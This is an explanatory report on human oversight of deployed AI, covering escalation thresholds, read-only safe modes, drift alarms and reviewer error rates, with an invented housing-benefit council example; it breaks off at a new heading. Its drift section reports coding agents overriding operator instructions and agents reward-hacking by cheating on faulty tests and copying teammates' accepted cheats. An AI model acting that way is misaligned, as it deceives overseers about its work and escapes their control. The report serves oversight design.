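# Human oversight failsafes for deployed AI: escalation to reviewers, read-only safe modes and plain-language decision reports

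## What the three failsafes are and what they guard against

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch the system and can step in when it goes wrong. Organisations that let AI decide benefit claims, loan applications or changes to software usually promise some form of it, and in some places the law requires it. Three safeguards recur in these promises. Escalation passes a case or an alarm from the system to a person with authority to decide. A safe mode restricts what the system can do when something seems wrong, so that it can do less harm. One version is read-only mode, in which the system can look things up and propose actions but cannot change anything. A decision report explains in plain language what the system decided, on what grounds, and how someone can contest it.

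Each safeguard relies on a person to notice and correct mistakes. How often people manage this is less certain than promised. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, warned in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that merely adding a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes.

### An invented case: housing-benefit claims

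In this example, an English council uses an AI system to decide claims for Housing Benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent. The council and its figures are invented, but the UK's Department for Work and Pensions already runs a risk-scoring tool for Housing Benefit awards, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel. The invented system goes further and makes the decision. A language model reads the payslips, bank statements and tenancy agreement and extracts figures for income, rent and household size. A fixed table of rules then turns those figures into a weekly award. Of the 200 claims the council receives a day, about 185 are decided this way without anyone there looking at them.

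A claimant then declares earnings of £900 a month, but the tax record shows £1,450. The council has set the system to stop whenever the two figures differ by more than a tenth. That rule is a trigger, the measured condition that causes an escalation or a change of mode. The claim goes to a reviewer, a person who checks a machine decision before or soon after it takes effect. The reviewer rings the claimant, learns that a second job ended last month, and enters £900. The EDPS gives almost the same example of a welfare system that should alert a person when income records conflict with declared income. It adds that nobody should assume this will happen automatically. A system may register high uncertainty and still continue if its designers built no way to hand the case to a person.

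Worcester City Council's *Welfare Reform Information* states that the two-child limit no longer applies to working-age Housing Benefit from 6 April 2026. Under the limit, the calculation generally counted only a family's first two children. Nobody at the invented council updates the rule table, so the system keeps applying the limit and underpays larger families without showing an error message. Reviewers notice the problem in the few such claims that reach them. Within three weeks they are correcting 40% of the escalated claims from families with three or more children, up from 3%, which sets off another trigger and puts the system into read-only mode. It can still read documents and draft awards, but it cannot issue decisions or change payments, so staff now decide all 200 claims a day themselves.

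*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a paper on software engineering, lists the possible responses to such an alarm: continue, retrain the model, roll back to an earlier version, use a fallback, or escalate. Retraining or rolling back would not help here because every earlier version applies the same abolished rule, so somebody has to correct the table.

Meanwhile a mother of three has had her letter. It gives the award, the income figure and its source, and the number of children in the calculation, which is two instead of three. It also says that she can ask the council for a review and, if she still disagrees, appeal to a tribunal, normally within one month of the decision. (This is the real route, as the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman describes it in *London Borough of Hackney (25 011 607)*.) The letter helps her only if it is a faithful explanation,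 meaning that it states the factors that actually produced the decision. If it wrongly gave her income as the reason, it would be just as easy to read but would hide the mistake.

Her challenge goes to a reviewer, and enough similar challenges would have triggered read-only mode sooner, so the safeguards can activate one another. They also rely on the same few staff, who go from checking 15 claims a day to deciding 200 when the system is in read-only mode.

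### Ethical drift and its sources

Some writers would call the trouble at the council ethical drift, a phrase with no settled technical meaning. Kleinman (2006), in *Ethical drift*, used it to describe a gradual erosion of ethical behaviour in nurses that the person does not notice. *Responsible Design Patterns for Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) applied it to software and proposed "ethical drift detection" as an engineering practice. In *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), it means a much quicker change in a model's conduct, from one prompt to the next, as a tester increases the pressure. The most useful definition for a deployed system is any change over time that takes its decisions away from the standards its operator set. At least five things can cause such a change, and a safeguard that reveals one of them can easily miss another.

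**Changed inputs.** Suppose many tenants start earning through delivery apps and receive a dozen small payments a week instead of one payslip. The model's assessment of their income becomes less accurate, even though nobody has changed the model. Engineers call a change in the inputs data drift. They call it concept drift when the relationship the model learned between inputs and answers no longer holds. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and practitioner sources on how organisations watch for such changes. It describes silent failures, in which a system stays up and returns technically valid answers while its accuracy or fairness declines. There are many tools for detecting this but little evidence that they work. Of the 78 sources that presented an approach or a tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation and only nine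 evaluated monitoring in live production.

If the council rents its language model from a supplier, it may not know when the model has been updated. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that a model's behaviour can change while its public name stays the same, and that an improvement in one respect may make it worse in another. For example, a model that invents fewer facts may also refuse more often. At the council, this might show up as a sudden rise in payslips marked unreadable.

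One risk is that an agent, an AI system that carries out a series of actions on its own, will exceed its instructions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models on programming work under instructions that clashed with values such as security and privacy. The agents readily dropped instructions that went against those values, and violations tended to increase as the agent's context, the text it works from, grew. This is awkward for an operator because the agent may be breaking a rule in a way that many people would approve of. For example, a benefits agent might black out bank details that the council had told it to pass on. *Agent Drift* (2026) stresses that behaviour can change like this without retraining, which suggests that the cause is the accumulated context and not the model's parameters.

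**Conduct learned from other agents.** There is unusually direct experimental evidence that agents can learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code was bound to fail, and instructions not to tamper with the tests or write code to fit them. An honest agent could fail the test or report it. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Vaid then let agents read a shared record of their teammates' work, in which an automatic check labelled each submission accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model's weights were fixed and the rule against cheating stayed in the instructions throughout, so testing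 one agent alone before deployment would have missed the problem.

Agents also copied cheats that a reviewer had caught. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked rejected, also cheated. When the record added that auditors had later withdrawn the acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. The timing of a warning mattered more. After an honest agent's warning, 20% cheated if the cheat had not yet been labelled in the record, and 82% if it was already marked accepted. A reviewer who stops one wrong decision may therefore not prevent the next if other agents can still read the first. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, all the tasks were programming problems, and one model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. How often anything similar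 happens among agents in a benefits office is unknown.

Standards can change while a system stays the same, as the law did in the April 2026 example. Such changes are common. DWP's *Social Security consequential amendments (four subject areas)* (2026) gives councils guidance on the regulations that removed the two-child limit. In *Introduction of the Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025* (2026), DWP tells them to apply that Act to decisions made on or after 2 December 2025, which alters how they treat some EU nationals. The same circular includes an escalation rule for human officials, under which anyone unsure how to proceed sends the case, with all the evidence, to a policy team. Social standards also change, but without a set commencement date. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) lists changing social norms among the causes of declining model performance. Monitoring that compares a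 system's outputs with its own past outputs cannot detect this sort of drift, because the outputs have not changed.

### Before, during and after

People can check a system before it acts, while it runs, or afterwards. In the first case, a reviewer must approve an action before the system can take it. The council might require this for any decision to stop a payment. Prior approval is the tightest control, but it is slow and can cause approval fatigue, in which reviewers become less attentive because they must approve many requests.

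In supervision during operation, a person watches alarms and live figures while the system acts, and can halt it. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks for "stop-the-line" authority here, so that an operator who suspects a systemic fault can pause the entire system without fear of reprisal.

An auditor examines a sample or a pattern of past decisions. The EDPS checklist suggests sampling a fixed share of the decision logs, such as 10%, and calls for both positive and negative outcomes in the sample. Positive outcomes matter because people appeal when a council refuses them, but hardly anyone appeals an award that is too high, so an audit may be the only check that finds it.

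*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a general framework for arrangements like these. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, being present is not enough, and an organisation has to assign someone the role and train them for it. The definition measures effectiveness by how far oversight makes harm rarer and less severe, so signing a form does not by itself make oversight effective.

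The framework divides oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, a person can halt, change or override a single output before it does harm, as the reviewer did with the £900 claim. In the systemic layer, people watch aggregate behaviour and retrain or redesign the system. The engineer who sees corrections rising among larger families works in this layer. The compliance layer enforces legal and contractual duties. At the council, this would be an officer who reads the DWP's circulars and orders a change to the rule table. In these terms, the April failure was a compliance failure. A reviewer caught it in the real-time layer, after weeks of wrong payments, only because a few of the affected claims happened to be sent for review for other reasons.

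Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three grades of effectiveness, each more demanding than the one before:

- **Handover:** people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Read-only mode depends on this.
- **Error detection:** people recognise inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it.
- **Synergy:** people intervene on wrong outputs and leave sound ones alone, up to the point where person and machine together do better than either would alone.

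The framework is conceptual. Its developers tried a template based on it in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, the template exposed a risk that it would be unclear which of two designated overseers was responsible. They did not measure whether using the framework reduces harm. This matters because, as In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* argues for general readers, having a human present can raise people's trust in an AI system even when it does not improve the decisions.

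### Counting what reviewers do

Four terms describe how a reviewer performs. The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous decisions that the reviewer stops. The false alarm rate is the share of sound decisions that the reviewer, or an automatic trigger, wrongly flags or overturns. The override rate is the share of all machine decisions that reviewers change. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It tends to lower all three rates.

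Suppose the council's system makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer checks every one. She stops 30 of the wrong ones, a catch rate of 60%, and overturns 19 of the 950 sound ones, a false alarm rate of 2%. She has changed 49 decisions, an override rate of 4.9%. The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, because nobody needs to know which decisions were right, but it is also the least informative. A reviewer who overturned 49 decisions, all of them sound, would have the same override rate. To measure the catch rate, somebody has to know which decisions were wrong, either by auditing them or by inserting known errors, which the EDPS checklist recommends where it can be done without affecting real people.

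A little algebra shows why synergy is so demanding. Let *e* be the share of machine decisions that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate. If every error the reviewer stops becomes a right decision, and every sound decision she overturns becomes a wrong one, then review reduces the number of errors only when

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

In the example, she corrects 30 wrong decisions and spoils 19 right ones, so errors fall from 50 to 39. If a better system made only 10 wrong decisions in 1,000, she would correct 6 and spoil about 20 at the same rates, and errors would rise from 10 to about 24. This calculation assumes that all errors are equally bad, which they rarely are, and real reviewers may grow more or less careful as mistakes become rarer. Even so, a reviewer who reduces errors in one system can increase them in another with no change in her skill.

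### Why supervisors lose the skill they need

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's paper on process plants and flight decks, argued that automation removes the practice a human supervisor needs. The machine takes the routine work, and the human watches it and takes over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so an experienced operator may become an inexperienced one after a long time spent monitoring. Knowledge suffers too, because people readily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. The operator then has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation.

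Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if an organisation installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough for the task, it is unclear what standard the human should use to judge the computer's decisions.

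Only part of this applies to a council office. A benefit claim does not run out of control in seconds, and Bainbridge thought that people working without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. But caseworkers would still lose knowledge. After two years of checking 15 flagged claims a day, they would have to decide all 200 themselves from the morning the system went read-only. They would have its drafts, but those come from the suspect rule table, and the newer staff would never have decided a routine claim. Bainbridge suggested a short spell of hands-on control in every shift, or a simulator if that wasn't possible. The EDPS checklist similarly asks for periodic tests of operators' decisions without the system's support. The council could have caseworkers decide a few ordinary claims by hand each week, though this will look hardest to justify when the system is running well. Bainbridge's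 final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

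## When a case should go to a person: the theory of thresholds

The invented council escalates a claim when declared and recorded earnings differ by more than a tenth, a figure somebody picked because it was round. The council could instead use the theory of thresholds to calculate a trigger from the cost of an error, the cost of a review, the skill of the reviewer and the chance that the machine is wrong. The algebra is easy, but it is hard to find out how likely the machine is to be wrong.

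### Chow's rule

The theory began with pattern-recognition machines that could decline to answer. A machine that declines its hardest cases makes fewer errors but leaves more work undone. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for declining. The machine should decline whenever the chance that its best answer is wrong exceeds the loss from declining divided by the loss from an error.

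*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and a refusal cost of 0.2. The machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2, and refuses in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer, so the estimate has to be accurate only near the thresholds.

When a system escalates a case, it declines to decide and passes the case to a person. Let *p* be the chance that the machine's decision is wrong, *L* the cost of an error and *c* the cost of a review. Letting the decision stand costs *p* × *L* on average, and a review by someone who never makes mistakes costs *c*. The case should therefore go to a person when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. If an error costs 100 and a review costs 5, the threshold is a 5% chance of error.

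Different errors rarely do equal harm, so one system may need several thresholds. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day. For illustration, they assumed costs of 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for an expert review. With a perfect reviewer, a day predicted to be safe should go to the expert if the chance of error is above 1%, and a day predicted to be too warm only if the chance is above 33%. In content moderation, where a single error may do little harm, the threshold can be higher still. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of an undetected error. At that ratio, even a perfect reviewer should see only decisions with a more than 64% chance of being wrong.

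### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each refusal and does not model what happens next. Later work often assumes a perfect reviewer. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) makes this assumption deliberately, to keep the effects of the threshold and the review budget visible. It leaves reviewer error to future work, but an organisation with real reviewers has to account for it.

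Let *h* be the reviewer's catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The reviewer will miss some errors, with probability *p* × (1 − *h*), and spoil some sound decisions, with probability (1 − *p*) × *f*. If both mistakes cost *L*, escalation is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *c* + *p* × (1 − *h*) × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L*,

which simplifies to

*p* × *h* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L*.

The left side is the harm the reviewer can expect to prevent. The right side is the price of the review plus the harm the reviewer can expect to do. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

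*p* > (*c*/*L* + *f*) / (*h* + *f*).

With *L* = 100 and *c* = 5, the threshold is 0.05 for a perfect reviewer and 0.10 for one who catches only half the errors. If the second reviewer also overturns 2% of sound decisions, the threshold rises to about 0.13. A council that employed this reviewer but kept the 0.05 threshold would lose, on average, by reviewing claims with a chance of error between 0.05 and 0.13. For example, reviewing a claim with an 8% chance of error prevents 4 units of expected harm, but it costs 5 and adds nearly 2 units of expected harm because the reviewer may overturn a sound decision.

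If review were free (*c* = 0), the rule would reduce to the earlier condition for review to reduce errors, and the same reviewer should leave alone any decision that is more than 96% likely to be right. If *c*/*L* is greater than *h*, no case is worth escalating, however doubtful.

Yu and colleagues describe their reviewer with a single accuracy figure and show that escalation improves overall accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the machine on the cases it escalates. Their model was right on about 93% of the days it escalated, so a reviewer had to do better than that. In simulation, a reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. The simulated reviewer was as accurate on hard days as on easy ones, so the simulation may overstate how well real people would do. Measuring how often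 real reviewers catch errors takes experiments, which this report covers later.

### Estimating the chance of error

To apply the rule, a system needs an estimate of *p* for each case. This usually comes from the model's own confidence, which can be used unadjusted only if it is calibrated, meaning that the model is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A constant bias moves the threshold. Suppose a council wants a person to see every claim with at least a 10% chance of error, but the model overstates its accuracy by ten percentage points. Claims will then reach a person only when the real chance of error is at least 20%.

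Biases of this size are common. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight language models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate it. The models overestimated their accuracy in two thirds of 304 combinations of model and condition. Average accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%, while the accuracy implied by the models' choices ranged from 76% to 97%.

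The models also had different accuracy thresholds for acting. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to escalate at an accuracy of about 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano at about 91%. An operator who replaced one with the other could drastically change the number of escalations without changing any settings. Newer models have overtaken all eight, but size and design did not predict the thresholds even within this group, so there is little reason to assume that a newer model has the right threshold.

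DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct the behaviour. Telling a small Qwen model that a wrong action cost four times as much as an escalation barely helped, raising correct choices from 62% to 64%, but adding extended reasoning raised them to 79%. Training the model to write out the expected-cost calculation brought it to essentially 100%, even on a kind of task it had not trained on. However, the prompt had supplied an accuracy figure for each case. Without that figure, the model made up its own and got about 84% of the choices right. The training had taught it to apply the rule, but it still could not reliably estimate *p*.

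An operator can also get very different confidence scores from one model by setting it up differently. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026), a November study of AI in public services, compared eight reasonable set-ups of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for sorting 1,200 questions put to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics. The set-ups differed in, for example, whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning first. Their accuracy, measured against human coders, was almost the same, between 68.2% and 70.3%. But a hypothetical rule flagging for review any answer with an extracted confidence score below 0.99 would have flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers, depending on the set-up.

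The rule helped somewhat in the default set-up, where it flagged 36% of answers and accuracy among the rest was 83.6%, compared with 69.6% overall. With step-by-step reasoning it flagged 0.9% and accomplished almost nothing, because nearly every score was close to 1 whether or not the label matched the human one. This may be partly an artefact, since the software sometimes read the score before the model had reached its final answer. But a public body could easily make the same mistake, and its reviewers would see only a short queue. No reviewers took part in the experiment, so it didn't measure what people would do with the flagged answers.

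Agreement between set-ups was not a safe substitute for confidence. Yorke found that all eight set-ups gave the same label on 908 questions, and that this label differed from the human coders' on 191 of them. The coders may have been wrong on some of those 191, but a council that escalated only the answers on which the set-ups disagreed would never review any of them.

### Training the router

An organisation can train a system to decide which cases to hand over, instead of setting a threshold by hand. Researchers call this learning to defer. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most of this work involves one model and one human, with the rule learned in advance from labelled data and recorded expert decisions. At the council, each training record would contain a claim, the correct award and the award a caseworker made. The system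 can decide the claim itself or defer to the caseworker, and training penalises it when the resulting award is wrong. It might learn that caseworkers are good at assessing self-employed income but no better than the machine at reading tenancy agreements, which the machine's confidence alone could not reveal. A simpler version leaves the model as it is and trains a second one to predict the first one's errors.

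Yu and colleagues compared some of these methods on the Columbia River, assuming a perfect reviewer and measuring costs in units of one review. Plain confidence with Chow's rule cost 0.416 a day. A trained predictor of errors cost 0.567, only slightly less than a fully automatic system tuned to the same costs (0.596). Two learning-to-defer methods cost 1.048 and 1.310, more than reviewing every day, though these were cut-down versions trained on simulated experts. The trained predictor was slightly better than confidence at ranking days by their risk of error, but it cost more because the cost-based threshold for "safe" days was 1%, and 1,195 training examples were too few to estimate risks that small. It beat plain confidence on six of 13 underlying models. It makes sense to start with calibrated confidence and add a trained router only if it lowers costs on later data.

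Once the router is in use, it is also hard to detect cases that it should have deferred but didn't. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers a system that learns the right answer only for cases it defers, and only after an expert has worked through the queue. Nobody checks the decisions it lets through, so it gets no evidence that it should have deferred them. To find such mistakes, a council would need to send reviewers a few confident decisions chosen at random.

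### One threshold, unequal groups

A single threshold can treat groups unequally in two opposite ways. In the first, the system is less certain about people from groups that are rare in its training data, so it refers more of them to a reviewer. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that this can amplify existing disparities. Claimants who are referred might wait longer or get a better decision, depending on the reviewer.

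In the second, the model is confidently wrong about a group, so its errors bypass review. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern when they tested models on five datasets of images and text. One task was to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, whose condition may be undiagnosed.

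Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more, but the worst-served group gained less or became less accurate. On a language task, abstaining on half the cases raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. On a task about hair colour in photographs, the worst-served group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose. The model was more likely to be wrong in that group when it was more confident, so a stricter threshold would have sent reviewers the cases it was more likely to get right.

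Jones and colleagues largely removed the problem by training models to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention. This requires data on group membership during training, which an organisation may not have or may not be allowed to record. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, instead adjust an existing model's outputs to meet set limits on abstention and on unequal treatment, using only unlabelled data. But equal referral rates don't guarantee equal protection, because if the confident errors are all in one group, reviewers could see 10% of each group's cases and still miss them.

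### Too few reviewers

The rule so far assumes that a reviewer is always free. If only *k* cases can go to review, Yu and colleagues show that it is best to send the *k* cases with the largest expected saving, stopping early if the saving falls to zero. Each extra reviewer is then worth less than the one before. When some errors are more serious than others, these need not be the most doubtful cases, because a small chance of an eviction may matter more than a large chance of a £2 mistake.

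At the council, reviewers can handle 15 claims a day. Suppose 30 claims exceed the threshold of 0.13, and the sixteenth in the ranking has a 25% chance of error. Reviewing it would save 6 units after costs, but the reviewers are already at capacity. Another review uses 5 units of staff time and displaces 6 units of benefit elsewhere, so its real cost is 11. Putting *c* = 11 into the formula raises the threshold to exactly 0.25. *Queue & AI* (2026) makes a similar correction by adding a congestion cost for reviewer time, equal to the extra waiting that a little more review would cause. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the cost of deferring also depends on the state of the queue, so a claim may be worth escalating only when the queue is short.

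Overwork may also make reviewers less accurate. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets the human's accuracy vary with the work already done and sets upper and lower limits on the workload. Under the threshold formula, if a heavier load cut the catch rate from 50% to 30%, the threshold would rise from 0.13 to about 0.22, and some of the extra escalations would no longer be worth making.

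### READY: choosing a threshold and testing it

An organisation can also work backwards from the reliability it wants. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, published a method for this in September. READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) treats the machine and its reviewers as one system, whose reliability is

(share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases) + (share reviewed × success rate of review).

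The method uses one set of cases to find the threshold that meets the target with the least review, then freezes that threshold and tests it on new cases. The policy passes only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound reaches the target. When Chatrath and colleagues chose thresholds that only just met their targets on the first set, 46% passed, compared with 95% when they aimed five percentage points higher.

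Researchers tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They used half the cases to set the threshold for sending a case to review and the other half to test it. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To pass at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five different confidence values, so the procedure found no usable threshold other than sending every case to review.

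READY can use a measured rate of review success, but this study had no clinicians reviewing cases and assumed a rate of 90%. Over a range of targets, lowering the rate to 80% increased the average share of cases needing review from 53% to 76%, and 311 of 496 policies then sent every case to a person. A 90% success rate is also hard to achieve. If half the escalated cases are wrong, a reviewer who corrects half the errors and wrongly changes 2% of the correct answers leaves only 74% of those cases right. To reach 90%, the reviewer would have to correct about 82% of the errors.

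The study reports the minimum review success rate each policy needs to pass, which was about 68% for Sonnet 5 and 80% for GPT-5.4. A 74% success rate would therefore be enough for Sonnet 5 but not for GPT-5.4. Before deployment, an organisation could compare the minimum with its own reviewers' success rate. It should measure that rate on escalated cases, since those are likely to be harder than average.

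### Triggers based on stakes

Some triggers depend on what the decision would do, regardless of confidence. For example, a rule may require a person to approve every stopped payment in advance, and some coding agents pause before deleting files. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025), an engineering framework, includes one check that passes a case to a person when uncertainty is too high and another that blocks an action when its expected harm is too high. Unlike the payment rule, the harm check still depends on a probability.

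The threshold formula can justify such a rule. Suppose that wrongly stopping a payment may lead to an eviction and costs 10,000, while wrongly blocking a justified stop costs the council 100. With the same reviewer (*h* = 0.5, *f* = 0.02, *c* = 5), escalation is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above about 0.14%, or one in 700. Few confidence scores can reliably distinguish one in 700 from one in 2,000, and checking whether a score does so would take thousands of audited decisions. Reviewing every case is then simpler and safer than relying on the score.

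Irreversibility matters because it raises *L* and removes the chance to correct the decision later. An underpayment that the council can correct next month is a weaker reason to escalate than an eviction. The drawback of a stakes trigger is that it sends many cases to the same few people, including routine cases as well as doubtful ones.

Another trigger escalates cases with unfamiliar inputs. Yu and colleagues applied their Columbia River model to ten stations elsewhere, where it was wrong on between 34% and 83% of days. Chow's rule, which relies on the model's confidence, escalated only 8% to 36% of them. A check that compared each day's measurements with the training data flagged every day at every station. Escalating every day was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only with a perfect reviewer and no limit on reviews. The check correctly detected that the model was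 working outside its training data, but did not show which days most needed review. It would not have helped when the two-child limit was abolished, because the claims looked the same as before.

### Alarms across many decisions

A trigger that checks one case at a time can miss a fault that affects thousands of them slightly. Detecting drift requires counting across many cases. The simplest tool is a control chart, which plots a figure such as the weekly number of errors and raises an alarm when it crosses a limit that ordinary variation rarely reaches.

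Suppose an auditor at the council checks 200 random decisions a week and finds every error in them. Normally 2% of decisions are wrong, so the auditor expects four errors. An alarm that goes off at nine errors will do so by chance in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the true error rate doubles to 4%, the expected number of errors rises to eight, and the alarm has about a 41% chance of going off each week. It will take two and a half weeks on average to go off, though about one time in eight it will still not have gone off after four weeks.

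Auditors also miss errors. If the error rate doubles, an auditor who catches only half the errors will count about four a week, the same number a perfect auditor would count at the normal rate. The alarm, set at nine errors a week, will then almost never go off. Lowering the threshold to six restores only part of the lost detection, and lowering it further causes more false alarms.

| Share of errors the auditor sees | Decisions checked a week | Alarm at | False alarms a week (true error rate 2%) | Detection a week (true error rate 4%) |
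|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 9 | 2% | 41% |
| Half | 200 | 9 | 0.02% | 2% |
| Half | 200 | 6 | 1.6% | 21% |
| Half | 200 | 5 | 5% | 37% |
| Half | 400 | 9 | 2% | 41% |

Missing half the errors has nearly the same effect as checking half as many decisions, so the council could compensate by doubling the sample. But 200 decisions a week is already 40 a day, and the office's reviewers handle 15 a day. The EDPS checklist gives a 10% sample as an example, which would be 100 decisions a week here. With that sample, even an auditor who missed nothing would have only about a 21% chance of detecting the change each week, at a similar false alarm rate.

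Change-detection tests use the data more efficiently by combining each week's errors with those from earlier weeks. A cumulative-sum test subtracts an allowance from each week's errors and adds the result to a running total, which resets to zero if it would become negative. With an allowance of six, weeks of seven, eight and seven errors add one, two and one to the total. That is enough to trigger an alarm set at four, but none of the three weeks would trigger a control chart set at nine. For the perfect auditor, the cumulative-sum test gives a false alarm about every 86 weeks instead of every 50, and detects the doubling almost as fast, in about 2.6 weeks on average.

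Overall counts can still hide a fault that affects one group. Basir proposes tracking how far a system's outputs for each group have moved from their starting point, and how far error rates differ between groups. When a figure passes a set limit, the operator might increase human review or return to an earlier version. Basir leaves the limits to policy and reports no test of the framework on a real system.

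Counting errors by group can work well when a fault is concentrated in one group. Suppose 20 of the 200 audited claims come from larger families, and all the extra errors fall on them, raising their error rate from 2% to 22%. An alarm set at three errors in this group would go off in 85% of weeks with the fault and 0.7% of normal weeks. However, the council would have to think of watching this group beforehand, and ten such alarms together would give a false alarm in about 7% of normal weeks.

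AI can help choose what auditors read. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes a method in which an AI scores items first, and people then review those where a human answer would add the most information. This could reduce the human work needed to decide whether the error rate has risen, provided the council knows how the AI's scores relate to the truth.

All these counts depend on auditors applying the right standard. In April 2026, an auditor who checked awards against the council's outdated rule table would have marked all the underpaid families' awards as correct. The auditor's catch rate for that fault would have been zero, and a larger sample would not have raised it.

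## How read-only and other safe modes are built, and what incidents show about them

An alarm helps little unless the system can then do something less risky than carry on. In the invented council example, the AI went into read-only mode and staff took over its decisions. Designers can also provide other restricted states, and the right one depends on how fast the harm is growing and what the system was in the middle of doing.

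### Four states

The table sets out a typical design for an AI agent. Real systems vary, and some have only an off switch.

| State | What triggers it | What still works | Half-finished actions | Who may restore normal operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | A person approves the release | Everything the system's permissions allow | The system completes them | Nobody needs to |
| Read-only | Unusual results, or a reviewer's suspicion | Looking things up and drafting | Steps already under way finish or reverse; the rest wait for a person | The team that runs the system, once it knows the cause |
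| Stopped | Serious or spreading harm, or a failure of the read-only controls | Logs and the manual process | They break off, and staff check each one | A senior person outside the team |
| Rolled back | A fault that began with a recent change | Whatever the earlier version could do | Staff cancel them or run them again on the earlier version | The person responsible for releases, after tests of a corrected version |

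Half-finished actions cause much of the trouble. A database can group several changes into one transaction, so that either all or none take effect, but an agent often works across systems that don't share transactions. It may pay a refund through a payment company, update the shop's records and then email the customer. If it stops after the first step, the records still show the refund as unpaid, and the next person to look may pay it again. Designers can give each payment a unique reference so that the payment company ignores a repeat. They can also write correcting actions for the steps that can be corrected, though the only way to correct an email is to send another.

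OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, shows that a stop may guarantee little. The monitor it describes reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. It works alongside the agent instead of approving each action first, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the conversation does not undo the action. Even when an alert shows that OpenAI has registered a block, the developer has to check whether the work stopped. There is no general way to resume a stopped conversation. Coverage depends on how the developer connects to the model. The monitor can stop some requests, only sends alerts about others, and does not cover one older interface.

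Entering a safe mode should usually be easier than leaving it. For example, a night-shift operator might be able to stop the system alone but need a second person's agreement to restart it. The agent should not be able to restart itself.

### Spacecraft, flight controls and driverless cars

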